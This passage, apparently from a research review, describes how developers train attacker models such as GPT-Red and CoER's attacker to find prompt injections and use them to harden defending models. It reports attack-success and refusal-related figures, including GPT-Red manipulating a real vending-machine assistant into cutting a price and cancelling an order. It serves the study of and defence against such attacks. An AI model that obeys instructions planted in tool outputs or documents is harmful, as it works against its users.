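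In the hardest case, a simple warning reduced successful attacks more than the training did. When Shi and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, and placed this warning after the retrieved text, new TAP attacks on the calendar task succeeded 10.8% of the time. With the same warning, attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.2% of the time. But the warning could interfere when a user does want to share private details, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well on more complex tasks.

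They report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences, level with other top models. That score rules out severe damage, but detecting a small loss would require comparing the model with the same model trained without the attacks.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI used far more computation to make its attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The model, also called GPT-Red, can use a terminal to write files and run code. A second tool sends a draft attack to the defending model and returns what the defender did, often with the defender's token probabilities and comments from judge models.

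GPT-Red can therefore revise an attack many times before submitting it. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defenders together by reinforcement learning:

1. Choose a task and a defender. The task might be to answer a question using a collection of documents.
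2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the output of one tool, and give the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a simulated password.
3. Let the attacker test and revise drafts, then submit a final attack.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it is not, the attacker gets no reward.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal. Reward the defender if it ignored the attack and completed the task. Update both.

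Step 4 stops the attacker from succeeding in ways that a real attacker could not. For example, someone who controls a web page can change its text but cannot rewrite the assistant's search tool or the user's own instruction files. GPT-Red could therefore change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Programs and language models checked its attacks and sometimes also enforced a length limit or a required format.

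For indirect injections, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites, because the defender can fail at its job even when the attack fails.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, much as some of the Go attackers did. Training against many defenders rewarded the attacker for finding weaknesses specific to each one. When the team trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

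The final GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a range of models up to GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, but give no absolute figure for the computation.

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people found one in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real assistant that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the assistant to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

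### Does the attacker need to learn?

Wallace and colleagues used a smaller GPT-5 model and tests of direct injections to compare three kinds of attacker for training a defender. The first was a frozen language model that wrote attacks without testing them. The second was also frozen but could query the defender and revise its attacks. The third could query the defender and also learned throughout training.

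The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. A frozen attacker that cannot query the defender produces attacks that do not depend on the defender's weaknesses, so it is similar to a very large stored set of attacks. The second attacker searches against the current defender, but its skill stays the same while the defender improves. The result suggests that searching throughout training may not be enough if the search does not get better.

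During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, so the attacker was not just replacing old strategies with new ones. When the team trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against.

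This is clearer evidence for training against a changing attacker than the Self-RedTeam experiments gave, because the comparison includes a frozen attacker that could disguise and revise its requests. However, the comparison covers only direct injections, and the learning attacker needed extra computation for its own training.

### Which method trained GPT-5.6?

OpenAI says it used GPT-Red to "adversarially train" GPT-5.6, but it seems to have made the attacks in advance. It generated them after GPT-Red had finished training. For one set, OpenAI also measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing, which it could only do if the attacks already existed.

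Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement mentions updating the attacks against GPT-5.6 during its training, so that training appears to have been closer to fine-tuning on counterexamples. The adversarial training happened one stage earlier, when GPT-Red and its defenders learned together.

GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models, so its attacks may miss weaknesses that are new in GPT-5.6. OpenAI can look for these in the next round, because it has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each new model since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and the announcement differ on which). Over several releases, this resembles the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go.

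### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on stored attacks and also let GPT-Red attack it directly. The direct attacks used the 2025 competition scenarios, and GPT-Red could query the model while revising its attempts. The table combines these results with tests from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety. Sol is one of three versions of the model:

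| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, new datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red, stored | Over 50%, up to 89% |
| Indirect injections in the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, new | Over 96% |
| Original attacks from the competition | People, stored | 100% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An earlier attacker, stored | 95.9% |
| Search and function-calling, GPT-5.6 Sol | Known attacks, stored | 91.0% |

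The improvement over earlier models is large. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning and 42.3% of the attacks on search and function-calling. The first row is also encouraging, because OpenAI kept whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks out of the training data. But the model still failed almost half the time in the hardest of those tests. Some of these failures may come from grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

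GPT-5.6 did better against new attacks than against some stored ones, partly because OpenAI chose the strongest stored attacks for the test, while the result for new attacks counts every attempt, including GPT-Red's unsuccessful drafts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect attempts and 0.05% of direct ones succeeded against Sol.

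An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed than one who tries once. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. But attempts are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others and GPT-Red learns from its failures. OpenAI ran these tests without its products' extra safeguards, which should make real attacks harder.

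Training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a stricter test, similar to what Tseng and colleagues did with their Go attackers. Wallace and colleagues do not report such a test. OpenAI also tested its own model, and its most adaptive tests used the attacker whose earlier attacks had trained that model. An outside attacker with different habits might find more weaknesses.

The gains seem specific to prompt injection. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. This is unsurprising because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI describes the jailbreak results as provisional.

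OpenAI reports that the training did not affect ordinary abilities. It also reports testing for needless refusals. The announcement gives no scores for either, so outsiders cannot judge how small a loss the tests would have detected.

### Co-evolution followed by fine-tuning

A smaller study separates some of the effects that OpenAI's tests combine. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, against an attacker that can plant several texts during one task. If the assistant ignores the first, the attacker can see what it did and change the next. Training has three stages:

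1. Fine-tune the attacker on successful attacks written by stronger models.
2. Train the attacker and defender against each other by reinforcement learning. Both also face earlier versions of their opponent, so that the defender keeps practising against old attacks.
3. Use the trained attackers against two stronger models. Keep the cases in which those models completed the task safely, and fine-tune the defender to copy them.

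In the second stage, the defender scores 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it and −1 if the attack succeeds. Refusing a task therefore scores higher than obeying an attacker but lower than completing the task safely.

The second stage is adversarial training with old opponents kept, and the third is fine-tuning on a stored set. The table shows what each added in tests with an adaptive attacker, averaged over three runs of the evaluation:

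| Training | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-evolution without earlier opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-evolution with earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Co-evolution, then fine-tuning | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-evolution without earlier opponents lowered the attack success rate by only about three percentage points more than training on fixed attacks did. Keeping earlier opponents lowered it by about two more. Most of the improvement came from the final fine-tuning, which trained the defender on complete examples of safe behaviour instead of only scoring its own attempts.

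Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the first two stages were necessary. They fine-tuned both the original model and the co-evolved one on the same amount of data. In one version, the stronger models had faced fixed attacks while producing the examples. In the other, they had faced the co-evolved attackers. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Starting model | Examples made under fixed attacks | Examples made under co-evolved attacks |
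|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-evolved | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Both changes helped, and they worked best together. But even the simplest combination, with the original model and fixed attacks, gave a lower attack success rate than co-evolution alone. In this study, good examples to copy mattered more than a live opponent. A live opponent still helped produce a better stored set, and OpenAI used GPT-Red for the same purpose.

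The defence held up well when the team froze the final model and trained the attacker further. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59% of the cases where it got a chance to attack. Giving a group of earlier attackers eight attempts per case raised their success rate from 0.25% to 4.97%.

The defender did worse against an outside attacker. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.4% against the original model. Co-evolution alone had already lowered the rate to 15.8%, so the final fine-tuning made little difference there. The near-zero result therefore seems partly due to the attackers coming from the same training process and base model as the defender. The method also needs stronger models to copy, which a developer of the strongest model does not have.

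### Outside tests and newer models

Results on other companies' benchmarks also suggest that GPT-5.6 is less robust than its best scores imply. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a comparison on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published the comparison, so it is not neutral. The benchmark also uses collected attacks instead of training a new attacker for each model, and rankings can change under adaptive attacks, as Shah and colleagues found with two defences for GPT-OSS-20B.

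Safeguards outside the model can also protect against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes two used with Opus 5. One scans incoming text for planted instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. With both switched on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Without them, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Blocking harmful actions can help even when the model has followed a planted instruction that nobody had thought to train against.

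Many of these tests give the attacker only one message per task, so they may miss weaknesses. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests of 15 models from five companies. For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate was 2.7% with a single prompt and 24.7% over several turns. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. For a few Amazon models, it fell. These attacks seem to have come from the user's side of the conversation, so the results are better evidence about direct injections than about text planted in documents.

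Many failed attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, based on Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If those attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.05% of attacks would succeed. But real attackers do not choose attacks at random, and one who finds a method that works can use it again. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

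The newest models have improved further on their developers' own tests. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI's October figures. If the tests are comparable with those from August, the failure rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, a much smaller improvement than the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to assess. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one to include successful attacks on that model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but a single working attack is enough to show that the model is not immune.
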